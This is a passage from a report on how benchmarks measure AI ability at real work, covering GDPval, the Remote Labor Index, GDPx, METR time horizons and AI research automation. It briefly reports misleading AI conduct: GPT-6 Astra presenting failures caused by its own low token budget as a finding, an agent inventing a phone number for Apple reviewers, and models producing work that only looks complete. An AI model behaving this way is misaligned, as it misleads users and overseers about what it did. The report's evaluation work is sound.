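- It does not satisfy the brief as well, or its quality is so much lower that a reasonable client would refuse it.
- It satisfies the brief as well, and a reasonable client would accept it.
- A reasonable client would accept it, and it is better overall than the professional's work.

The automation rate is the share of projects that receive either of the two favorable verdicts. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed checklists and found that they weren't enough, because a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards.

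The Remote Labor Index reports that evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time. Most of that agreement could come from the low pass rate, so it doesn't show that the grading was more reliable than GDPval's, where agreement was 71%. If two evaluators each passed 2.5% of projects at random, they would agree about 95% of the time (0.025² + 0.975²), nearly always because both failed the project.

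Scores have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July 2026, gives an automation rate of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The previous record was 4.17%. Anthropic has released two newer versions of Fable since July, so the best current models may well do better.

Some of the rise is due to a better set-up. In the July tests, each model had a desktop computer with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a graphics processor where needed. A separate critic agent reviewed each draft as a demanding client would, and the working agent revised it until the critic accepted it or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per unit of text. The Center set these caps high enough that few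 projects would reach them, so the larger budget probably explains little of Fable 5's lead.

### Why two tests of real work disagree

GPT-5.2 took both tests, which rules out a difference between models as the explanation.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Where the work comes from | 44 mostly digital occupations with high total wages | 23 categories of online freelance work |
| Time an expert needs | 7 hours on average | 28.9 hours on average (median 11.5) |
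| What counts as success | An expert prefers the model's work or calls it a tie | The work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it |
| GPT-5.2's result | Parity with experts | 2.5% |

The data don't support project length as the explanation, even though the freelance projects take people longer. The Center for AI Safety grouped projects by how long the professional had taken and found that models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Models could not transcribe a piece of music, which takes a skilled person little time, but they finished in minutes some digital art and programming projects that would take people hours.

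The standard for success doesn't explain the gap by itself either, because the Remote Labor Index is in one respect easier to pass. A deliverable slightly worse than the expert's loses on GDPval, but it can still pass on the Remote Labor Index if it meets the brief and a client would accept it. Both tests also supply the materials in advance and leave out work that requires talking to people, so neither is much more realistic than the other in those respects.

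The kind of work differs much more. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as testing tasks that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration, which models already did fairly well. Freelance work includes far more design, animation, architecture and audio. It often requires operating graphical software and looking at or listening to the result, and the Center for AI Safety calls computer use one of current agents' weakest skills. Computer use is improving, though. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

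A whole project also has more places to fail. One architecture brief in the index called for a floor plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive bathroom image made with an image generator, but the 3D model it supposedly showed was untextured and misshapen. Only someone who opened the 3D file could tell that the work behind the image was missing.

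An experiment with automated grading suggests that the bathroom project was not an isolated case. The Center built an AI judge and tuned it so that its overall pass rate on older models matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. On newer models, the judge passed far more projects than people did: 17.9% versus 6.25% for GPT-5.5, and 18.8% versus 8.33% for Opus 4.8, though it still ranked the models in nearly the right order. So newer models had become better at producing work that looks acceptable, and their real success rate had risen less than the judge's scores implied.

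GDPval's human experts spend much longer on each comparison than this judge did, and they are harder to fool. But when a task ends in one report or spreadsheet, a grader has fewer chances to discover that underlying work is missing. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from this and how much from the type of work, because nobody has published a test that varies one and holds the other fixed.

### Epoch's test on its own staff's work

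Epoch AI tested six leading models on 11 realistic tasks, with graders who knew the job thoroughly because it was their own (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model had roughly the context a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It made one attempt at each task, without human help.

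In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the items on the rubric that Epoch would apply to an employee. Yet Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if a person had submitted it. In a November 2026 follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong tested newer models and again found that none met the standard for employees.

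A model can get a respectable score on a task and still produce a worthless result, as one of the research tasks shows. GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models in a pilot experiment, a small trial before a larger study. It also had to set a token budget, which limits how much text a model may produce, including its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra set the limit too low, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the tested models could do, although its own settings had caused them.

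A rubric for this experiment could have ten equally weighted items, such as a clear question, working code, a sensible choice of models and a readable chart. Work that missed only the item for a valid token budget would score 90%, even though its main conclusion would be false. Epoch's rubric may not have items like these, but any score that adds up separate items has the same weakness when the value of the others depends on one of them.

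A researcher who saw that a fifth of the answers were blank would probably raise the limit and rerun the experiment, and the model would still have saved a good deal of time. If nobody checked, the false finding would be used to design the next experiment. So 65%, like a high exposure score, is compatible with very little ability to do the work alone.

Hong and colleagues also warn that 65% doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because the items the models met may have been the easy ones. Models could suggest promising research directions, for example, but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could carry out. They did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that depends on judgment. Fable 5.1 produced a chart cluttered with information even when given many examples of Epoch's graphic style.

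Every output failed, but Epoch had already removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart in one try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that drops tasks once models can do them will always show models failing. This one also covered only 11 tasks from one small organization, so its results don't show how common such failures are elsewhere. The test is useful because it describes the failures in detail, which an average over hundreds of tasks tends to hide.

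Allowing only one attempt per task is another reason for care when drawing conclusions about danger. One attempt fairly tests whether a new colleague can be trusted with an assignment, but someone trying to misuse a model can run it a hundred times and keep the one result that works.

### GDPx and the case against starting from O*NET

According to *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), GDPval was still the most popular general benchmark in companies' announcements of new models more than a year after its release. Kan, Megalaa and Patel consider it badly out of date because its designers chose the tasks before agents were in wide use. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, which studies the chip and AI industries, released a replacement, also called GDPx, in November 2026. Its 206 tasks were written with 14 specialized data companies and cover 11 domains, including cybersecurity, biology, software engineering,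 chip design and recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build better AI).

Kan and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to choose tasks by share of GDP or from the O*NET list of occupations. They expect AI's first trillion dollars of revenue to come from a few sectors that can earn a high return on the most capable models. Much ordinary work doesn't justify the price of such a model, and a benchmark that includes this work in proportion to its share of the economy consists mostly of tasks that no longer distinguish the leading models. GDPx therefore excludes government, real estate and insurance.

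A similar argument applies to danger as well as money. Severe harm would also come from a few kinds of work, and a sample that represents the whole economy will contain little of them. GDPx has more of this work than GDPval is likely to, because computer security, biology and AI research happen to be lucrative as well as risky. But GDPx scores don't describe the economy as a whole. Nobody can say what share of any job they represent, whereas with a benchmark that starts from O*NET, we can at least identify which part of the country's paid work it samples.

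At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by late November GPT-6.2 Astra held the record at 19.3%, with Fable 5.2 at 16.4%. The test is deliberately hard, because a test on which leading models fail most tasks can distinguish new models for longer. Kan and colleagues describe Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra as already pushing the boundaries of human knowledge, so they don't read 12% as a sign of weak models.

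GPT-6 Astra scored 9.6% on GDPx and 65% on Epoch's staff tasks. Fable 5.1 scored 8.5% and 65%. The same models scored lower on GDPx because its tasks are harder and, in law and finance, it gives credit only for complete success, while Epoch gave credit for each part of the work that met its standard. Almost every model scored zero in those two domains at launch. In their November comparison, Kan and colleagues switched to partial credit so that they could distinguish between models in law and finance.

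Safety measures also lowered the scores of some models. Anthropic and OpenAI run classifiers, filters that detect and block risky requests, and these sometimes stopped their models from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (research on making AI systems behave as intended). Kan and colleagues found that Meta's Muse Wonder Full was the best available model for cybersecurity. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led in biology, which they think is likely because its classifiers are weaker. They publish rankings with and without the three affected domains, and say either can be defended as correct.

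Which ranking is right depends on the question. A customer wants to know what the product will do, so a refusal counts as a failure. An assessor measuring how much help a member of the public could get from the product also has reason to count refusals. But the blocked domains include those where it matters most to know what the underlying model can do, and an assessor learns almost nothing about that from a blocked request, because a highly capable model and an incapable one would both score zero.

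### How much work the tests cover

Even together, these benchmarks sample a small part of the work people do. GDPval's 44 occupations are about 5% of the 831 for which its researchers calculated total wages, though they were chosen because those totals were high. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of the 64 categories on Upwork's list, narrowed from 43 that Mazeika and colleagues judged suitable for testing. They used Upwork's list because O*NET, which describes long-term occupations, fitted freelance work less well.

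Most of the omissions have practical reasons. GDPval leaves out physical work and tasks that depend on unwritten know-how, personal data, specialized commercial software or communication with other people. The Remote Labor Index leaves out both physical work and projects that require contact with a person. It also excludes search-engine optimization, where the results take time to appear, and back-end programming, which evaluators can't easily inspect in a web browser.

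These choices make grading possible, but they favor work that ends in a file an expert can judge. They also remove much of the uncertainty from a job, because GDPval supplies all the context in the request, and finding out what needs doing is often a large part of real work. Performance fell when Patwardhan and colleagues gave models less context in a separate experiment.

The work these tests omit matters for judging danger. An intruder in a computer network has to discover how the network is laid out, and defenders may respond during the attack. Someone trying to grow a pathogen has to deal with cultures that fail for no obvious reason. In any long autonomous task, actions have delayed consequences that change what should be done next. These conditions are hard to include in a request with reference files and a single deliverable. A model's success on such requests doesn't establish how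 well it would do under these conditions, and its failure to animate an advertisement is irrelevant to them.

### What a high or low score shows about ability

When graders prefer a model's legal memo to an experienced lawyer's, this shows that the model can write such a memo from complete instructions. The finding holds even if no law firm ever buys the product.

Writing a good memo is weak evidence of a dangerous capability, since many models that can do it could not break into a network. Success on a hard GDPx cybersecurity task would be much stronger evidence than a dozen GDPval wins in accounting, if the task involves finding and exploiting a weakness rather than just describing one.

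A low score is harder to interpret because the overall percentage does not separate its possible causes: lack of ability, poor elicitation, a safety filter, one disqualifying mistake in otherwise good work, and failures unrelated to the danger in question.

Low scores on the Remote Labor Index can give false reassurance that AI agents are far from doing serious work independently. The best result in 2025 was 2.5%, and agents were indeed far from completing whole freelance projects on their own. But a model could be an excellent programmer and still score near zero, because the projects left out back-end programming and gave heavy weight to visual design. The best score then rose more than sixfold in under a year, partly because evaluators gave the models better tools and a second agent to criticize their drafts.

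Results by task or domain are more useful than totals. If a model fails every task that requires designing and interpreting an experiment, even with good tools and several attempts, that is some evidence that it can't yet do research alone. The evidence is stronger if evaluators read the failed work and find the same kind of mistake, as Epoch did with the token budget, and weaker if a small change to the prompt fixes the mistakes, as happened with GPT-5's black squares.

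## Does success on job tasks show that a model can work alone for long stretches?

Many job tasks take people hours or days, so a model that completes them might seem able to work alone for that long. One way to check is to test whether success falls as tasks get longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that success on software tasks drops steeply with length, but MIT's FutureTech research group found that success on O*NET tasks hardly drops.

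Most of the evidence suggests that the result was flat because the "long" tasks in the test lacked what makes long work hard. The flat result could also mean that models can handle long work, but less of the evidence supports that explanation.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and reported that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

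The suite behind METR's figures for early 2026 has 228 tasks: 66 very short software tasks, 157 tasks from a larger set called HCAST, and five AI research tasks from RE-Bench. The shortest takes people about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. The longer tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each comes with complete instructions and a program that scores the result.

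To measure how long tasks take people, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them generally the same instructions and tools as the model, and asks them to work as fast as they can (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which a single very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a reanalysis by two Berkeley statisticians (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), reports that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

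Each model attempts each task several times, with tools and without human help. METR then fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter than h.

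METR used this method in March 2026 to put Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide range to a shortage of very long tasks, many of which have guessed rather than measured lengths. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task suite.

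METR's own checks show how much a single horizon estimate depends on details. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. When a METR researcher changed only those failures to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. This happened because one curve is fitted to short and long tasks together. Without the failures on short tasks, the curve could drop more steeply and cross 50% sooner.

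Other corrections would move the horizon estimates in opposite directions. Correcting errors in the longest task lengths would probably lower the best models' horizons, perhaps by about 30%, though METR considers this very uncertain. METR also ignores failed human attempts. Accounting for them raised horizons by 28–47% in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026). The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, so METR's evidence for the trend is much stronger than its evidence for any one model's horizon.

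Nguyen and Fithian found that, for AI models, tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard as tasks that take them 30. Increasing a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Over the whole suite, however, the time a task takes people is a good predictor of how hard it is for AI.

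### The MIT study of O*NET tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covers much more of the economy. If success falls steeply as tasks get longer, each new model will suddenly master tasks that its predecessors nearly always failed, like a wave crashing over one group of workers. If success barely changes with task length, it will rise gradually across tasks of every length, like a tide.

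The MIT team started with 18,786 O*NET tasks and used GPT-4 to keep those where a language model might save at least 10% of the time, a much lower threshold than the halving test. That left 11,768 tasks. GPT-5 then wrote specific examples of each task, called instances, in no more than about 150 words. The published results cover 6,648 tasks and 12,078 instances.

The answers came from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. Five models answered each instance in at most 700 words. The raters were people in the US with at least six months' experience in the occupation, and they did not know that the answers came from AI. They rated how a manager would view each answer on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 or more means usable without edits, and estimated how long the task would take a person. Mertens and colleagues discarded about 43% of the data they collected, mostly for signs of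 careless or implausible responses, which left 60,845 ratings.

On average, 60% of answers were usable without edits, and raters gave 27% the top score, which meant the work was better than an average worker's. The median task took people 2.75 hours, and a tenth of the tasks took 25 hours or more. Yet a tenfold increase in task length lowered the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points.

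### How different the two curves are

To compare the studies, we need both slopes in the same unit. Mertens and colleagues report theirs in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A tenfold increase in task length lowers the log-odds by 0.27.

METR's slope can be worked out from any model's 50% and 80% horizons. GPT-5's 50% horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes. Its 80% horizon is 25 minutes, a figure from METR's GPT-5 report that tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes on the forum LessWrong. Odds of success are 1 to 1 at the first length and 4 to 1 at the second, so the log-odds differ by ln 4, or 1.386. The slope per tenfold increase is

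−ln 4 / log₁₀(137 / 25) = −1.386 / 0.739 ≈ −1.88

That is about seven times as steep as the MIT slope. The table shows the success rates that the two fitted curves imply.

| Time a person needs | GPT-5 on METR's tasks | 41 models on the MIT tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 69% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 63% |
| 10 hours | 23% | 57% |
| Each tenfold increase multiplies the odds of success by | 0.15 | 0.76 |

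The columns describe different models, so only the rates at which success falls can be compared. GPT-5's success rate also falls faster than that of some other models on METR's suite. METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply an 80% horizon of a little over an hour and a slope of about −1.3. Mertens and colleagues reanalyzed METR's 2025 data and got −1.08. Even the shallowest of these slopes is four times the MIT figure.

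A time horizon is nearly meaningless when the success curve is as flat as MIT's, because it depends so heavily on the success rate chosen. MIT's curve, an average of 41 models, some of them from 2023, crosses 50% at about 100 hours. By METR's definition, that would be a time horizon more than forty times GPT-5's. Yet even the best models in the MIT data succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks shorter than about five minutes.

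Growth rates have the same problem. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the length of task the best models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, a shorter doubling time than METR's. But the log-odds of success rose by only about 0.41 per year. If success fell with task length as steeply as it does for GPT-5, the same improvement would double the task length only about every 16 months. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to describe progress by the change in success rates, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

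### What could explain the gap

The MIT data rule out several simple explanations, at least as the main cause.

METR's suite contains tasks that take seconds and O*NET's doesn't, but near-certain success on these trivial tasks seems to explain little of the steepness of METR's curve. When Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest tasks from METR's data, the slope only changed from −1.08 to −0.99.

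Most individual models' curves were no steeper than the combined curve for all 41 models. This suggests that the combined curve is not flat mainly because of pooling, which can flatten a curve by averaging strong and weak models that begin to fail at different points. The slope was −0.32 for models with more than 100 billion parameters and −0.23 for smaller ones.

Pooling occupations doesn't explain it either. For computer and mathematical jobs, the closest match to METR's subject matter, the slope was −0.29. In half of the 22 job families, Mertens and colleagues could not distinguish the slope from zero.

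Raters' guesses about how long a task takes are surely inaccurate, and random errors in those guesses make the measured slope flatter than the true one. But in a simulation by the MIT team, the typical guess had to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to flatten a true slope of −1.08 to −0.27. METR's researchers also estimate some task lengths without timing anyone, and the variation they report implies a typical error of about a factor of two.

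The simulation doesn't cover another kind of error, in which the rater's time estimate and the model's answer refer to different work. A rater may correctly report that designing a staff training program takes a week, but the model only has to write a description of a program, which might take an experienced person an hour.

The remaining explanations are harder to separate because the studies differ in all of them at once. One is how tasks were selected. GPT-4 and GPT-5 screened out MIT tasks where a language model would be of little help, as well as instances that needed outside information or a non-text answer. METR's selection was almost the reverse. One of the original paper's main authors writes for METR that its designers mostly build tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two. Both choices probably affect long tasks most. Real work often takes a long time because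 people have to find information or try things out, and the MIT screening removed that part.

Differences in grading might also explain the gap. METR's programs check whether the result works, while the MIT raters judged whether it looked usable. Suppose that true success on the MIT tasks fell as steeply as GPT-5's does on METR's, and that the raters made random mistakes. To produce the MIT column in the table, they would have to accept about 53% of the bad answers and reject about 30% of the good ones. Such raters could hardly tell good work from bad, and the improvement of 8 to 10 percentage points a year that Mertens and colleagues observed would imply a true improvement of around 50 points a year. Random mistakes therefore can't explain the whole gap.

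Raters could still be more lenient with longer tasks. One five-minute task was to split a restaurant bill three ways, with happy-hour discounts and two tax rates. A rater could see that one model had charged each of the two parties sharing a plate of calamari the full price. A rater can't check a plan for a nine-month leadership program this way and can only judge whether it sounds reasonable. There were about as many ratings as answers, so nearly every answer had a single rater, and the data can't show how often a second rater would have agreed.

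Then there is the number of steps that depend on one another. Mertens and colleagues offer a simple theory in which a task requires some number of critical steps, and one fatal error ruins the result. In this theory

slope = −γ / σ

where γ is how fast the number of critical steps grows with the task's length, and σ is how much the number of steps a model can complete before its first fatal error varies unpredictably. If γ is 1, a task ten times as long has ten times as many critical steps. Suppose that is true of METR's tasks and that σ is the same in both studies. The MIT slope would then imply a γ of about 0.14, meaning that a task ten times as long has only 1.4 times as many critical steps.

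It would fit the exercise well if longer tasks added few extra steps, since a 700-word answer has limited room for a long chain of steps, whether the original job took an hour or a week. But the slope depends only on the ratio of γ to σ, so less predictable outcomes, including erratic ratings, would also make it flat. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to give models the same long tasks both as written answers and as work to carry out with tools, and grade both the same way.

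Other tests suggest that METR's steep curve is less typical than it appears. On the Remote Labor Index, success didn't fall with length either, though so few projects succeeded that a decline would have been hard to see. OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a freelance programming job, a rough guide to the hours it takes, and a model's chance of completing it. METR found only a weak link between how long video-understanding tasks take people and how often AI succeeds at them. A task's length predicts its difficulty for AI only in some kinds of work, so evaluators need to show the link for each set of tasks before treating long tasks as hard.

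### Why a long task can require little planning

People spend much of their working time on things a model can skip or do faster, such as reading, typing, waiting for replies and looking things up. Some tasks are also long only because they repeat the same work many times. METR doesn't count these as long tasks. It treats solving a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share the work. Its standard example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

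The leadership program shows that an O*NET task can take a person a long time without requiring a model to work alone for long. The instance describes a manufacturer with 1,200 employees, a union, three shifts and a budget of $150,000, and the model has to produce selection criteria, a curriculum and a way to measure results. A training specialist would presumably spend much of the week finding out what managers want and revising the plan when they object. The model gets the constraints in the prompt and writes one answer, which it doesn't have to revise because nobody objects.

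Another example is the O*NET task "Train people in computer system use". The model had to plan a session to move 25 employees to new login software within a week. One answer that the MIT researchers present as good gives a timed agenda, fixes for common problems and arrangements for a visually impaired employee. The document is useful, but the task statement is about training people, and the model didn't have to run the session or help anyone who got locked out of their account.

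A single written answer, like a single GDPval deliverable, can't show whether a model could use the results of one step to choose the next or recover from a mistake, because the model never sees the consequences of what it writes. It may plan a little, since a good schedule has to satisfy several constraints at once, but it doesn't have to carry out the plan.

Success on the MIT tasks is thus weak evidence that a model can act alone for long, since a model without that ability could easily succeed. Success on METR's longer tasks is considerably stronger evidence, at least for software, because the agent works with tools over many steps and its early mistakes remain in the files it has to use later. Mertens and colleagues, who were studying automation in the labor market, don't claim otherwise, and they acknowledge that their method excludes work that involves outside files and software or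 repeated exchanges with people.

### What a time horizon doesn't mean

People often interpret time horizons as a direct measure of autonomy. METR and its researchers have published several corrections:

- A time horizon is not how long a model can run by itself. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance at tasks that take a person two hours, and it usually finishes them several times faster than the person would.
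- It is not precise. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.
- It does not carry over to other kinds of work. METR extended its method to areas such as self-driving and computer use in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software.
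- An eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do an employee's day of work. METR's timings come from people who are new to the task, so they are closer to what a new hire or a freelancer would need.
- People can't safely delegate everything shorter than the 50% horizon. Some work is worth automating only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time, and METR would need about 300 varied tasks of each length to measure a 99% horizon.
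- Doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work automated. A model may need help half as often, but each remaining failure may be more complicated and take longer to fix.
- A horizon of months or years has no clear meaning yet. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most human projects of that length involve working with others.

The 50% figure also combines tasks that a model reliably completes with tasks it reliably fails. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models: in 83% of cases, repeated runs on the same task all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if only chance separated the runs. This limits what someone misusing a model could gain by retrying. For GPT-5, more attempts would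 help only with the mixed third, so even a very patient user would complete only about two-thirds of such tasks. If every attempt instead had an independent 50% chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one success 99.9% of the time.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. A model with a long horizon might therefore do poorly on a long project that has no automatic check for success.

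METR addressed part of this problem in November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated its measurements. The new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. For example, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models on coding and mathematics by having a program check each answer, which is much harder to do when success is vaguely defined or takes months to confirm.

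### Open-world evaluations

Longer benchmarks still have to be specific enough to score. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue for adding open-world evaluations. In these, an agent takes on one or a few long, messy tasks, usually in a real setting, and researchers study in detail what it did instead of calculating an average score. Researchers can step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability they are testing, such as a CAPTCHA.

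Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can overstate ability, because a task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train on. They argue that benchmarks can also understate ability, because an agent may fail for a trivial reason and because nobody can afford to give a model every advantage on hundreds of tasks. For example, Anthropic spent about $20,000 on a single project in which Claude agents built a C compiler, a program that turns source code into software a computer can run.

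In their own first trial, Kapoor and colleagues had an agent develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The programming was easy, but the agent also had to sign the app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and pass the review. It succeeded with one avoidable intervention, after it lost track of where it had stored some login credentials.

The trial cost about $1,000. Only $25 of that was for development, and nearly all the rest was spent checking whether Apple had finished its review. This waiting is another reason not to treat the length of a run as a measure of its difficulty. The agent noticed the expense and changed its approach to use less text without anyone telling it to. This is a small example of the adjustment that a single written answer can't reveal.

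It also made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers. A benchmark that checked only whether the app appeared in the store would have counted the run as a success. For assessing the danger of autonomous action, the invented number may be the more important finding, because it shows what the agent did when it had no honest answer and nobody was watching closely.

How much the intervention matters depends on the danger being assessed. An assessor worried about misuse can largely ignore it, because a criminal could also remind an agent where its passwords are. For an assessor worried about a model acting with no human help, forgetting where its passwords are is a failure that might stop the model, so the run is better described as a near success. Kapoor and colleagues recommend recording every intervention, since headline results can otherwise exaggerate how much the agent did alone.

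A success in an open-world evaluation shows that something is possible, but not how often it would happen. A single failed run doesn't rule out a dangerous capability, since the agent might succeed on the next attempt. These tests are too few and too varied to rank models, and two runs of the same agent can differ more than runs of different agents. The logs can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so reviewers may miss important behavior.

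## Can a list of research tasks show how close AI is to automating AI research?

A model that can work alone on software for many hours could do part of the research that produces better models. The rest of that research includes choosing what to study, running experiments on expensive chips and judging what the results mean. Models may be good at some of this work and poor at the rest, and a list of the tasks could show which. O*NET is the obvious place to look for such a list.

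### O*NET's nearest entry

The O*NET occupation closest to a researcher at a leading AI company is Computer and Information Research Scientists. O*NET lists 15 tasks for it, and the first is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software".

That statement covers both a student fixing a program that crashes on a laptop and an engineer finding out why a training run on thousands of chips has stalled. Models could do the first long before the second, but a rater has to give both the same label. If the task gets the top label because of the easy cases, the label can't change when models learn to do the hard ones. In 2023, the halving test's instructions already gave the top label to another task in this occupation, applying theoretical expertise to new technology.

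These 15 statements don't show whether AI can choose experiments or only write the code for them. O*NET covers the whole US economy, so it can't be expected to describe such a new and specialized job in detail.

### Epoch's list of research tasks

In June 2026, Epoch AI published *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D*, a proposal by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho for an O*NET covering only AI research. It divides the research work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks, drawn from published research and brainstorming. The three researchers present it as a first attempt and as their own view rather than Epoch's. The tasks fall into six categories that follow the research cycle. Envisioning's *O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists them as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate.

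The work in "Run" might start with a finished benchmark and its supporting software and end with a set of results. The category has three subcategories: monitoring runs, operating the hardware, and keeping models available to their users. Monitoring means watching a training run or a test, catching problems as they emerge, and getting the run back on course. Each subcategory contains several tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The examples in the last column below are invented.

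| Rating | What AI contributes | What this could look like in monitoring a training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | An engineer watches the charts alone |
| 1 | Occasional convenience, with no change in how people work | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
| 2 | Help with parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI writes a script that plots the model's error rate |
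| 3 | Large chunks of the task under close direction | AI traces a jump in the error rate to bad data, and the engineer decides what to do |
| 4 | Most of the task from a general request, with a person supervising and approving | AI watches overnight and prepares a restart, which the engineer approves in the morning |
| 5 | The whole task, with little or no human involvement | AI finds the fault, restarts the run and records what it did |

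This scale suits a risk assessor better than the halving test because the rating depends on how much a person still has to do. A tool that halves an engineer's time but needs constant direction gets the top label in the halving test but only a 2 or 3 on this scale. Denain, Kwon and Ho also split a task whenever they thought AI would automate its parts at very different times, which reduces the compound-task problem. They made especially fine divisions in work that depends on research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about how well AI can do it.

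The ratings are still opinions, as their authors stress, but for some tasks there is little other evidence. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) describe monitoring large training runs as tricky work that relies on rules of thumb and improvised fixes. They find only limited data on how well AI helps with it, so a rating for that task can't be much better than the rater's impression. Denain, Kwon and Ho suggest that companies could replace such impressions with internal tests, surveys of their researchers, or usage logs sorted by task.

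Averaging the ratings would also be misleading, because they rank levels of automation without measuring the distance between them. If every task is rated 3, a person directs all the work. If half the tasks are rated 5 and half are rated 1, the average is still 3, but AI does half the tasks by itself. Reporting how many tasks have each rating avoids this problem.

A harder problem is that the list describes how people do research, and AI may do it differently. For example, people write memos to tell colleagues what they found, but AI systems might share results another way. The memo task could then keep a low rating forever without slowing research. Denain, Kwon and Ho acknowledge that AI might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all, and that a list based on human work would then miss what mattered. They also note that nobody knows which tasks AI must automate before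 research starts to accelerate sharply. New tasks can appear too, such as reading the logs of a hundred AI agents to find out what they did. So the share of the original tasks that AI can do doesn't prove whether people are still needed, even when that share is near 100%.

### Why the share of tasks is not the speed of research

Suppose AI takes over 48 of 60 research tasks. Research is then 80% automated by count, but the speedup depends on how long those 48 tasks used to take and how long the other 12 still take.

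Let p be the share of working time that used to go to the tasks AI speeds up, and s the number of times faster they now go. A project that took one unit of time now takes (1 − p) for the unchanged work plus p/s for the rest. The speed of research, compared with before, is therefore

speed = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. If AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster, the project takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, so research goes about 3.6 times as fast. If AI does half the work instantly, research goes only twice as fast, because the other half still takes as long as before.

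| Share of working time that AI speeds up | Research speed if that work goes 10 times faster | Research speed if that work takes no time |
|---|---|---|
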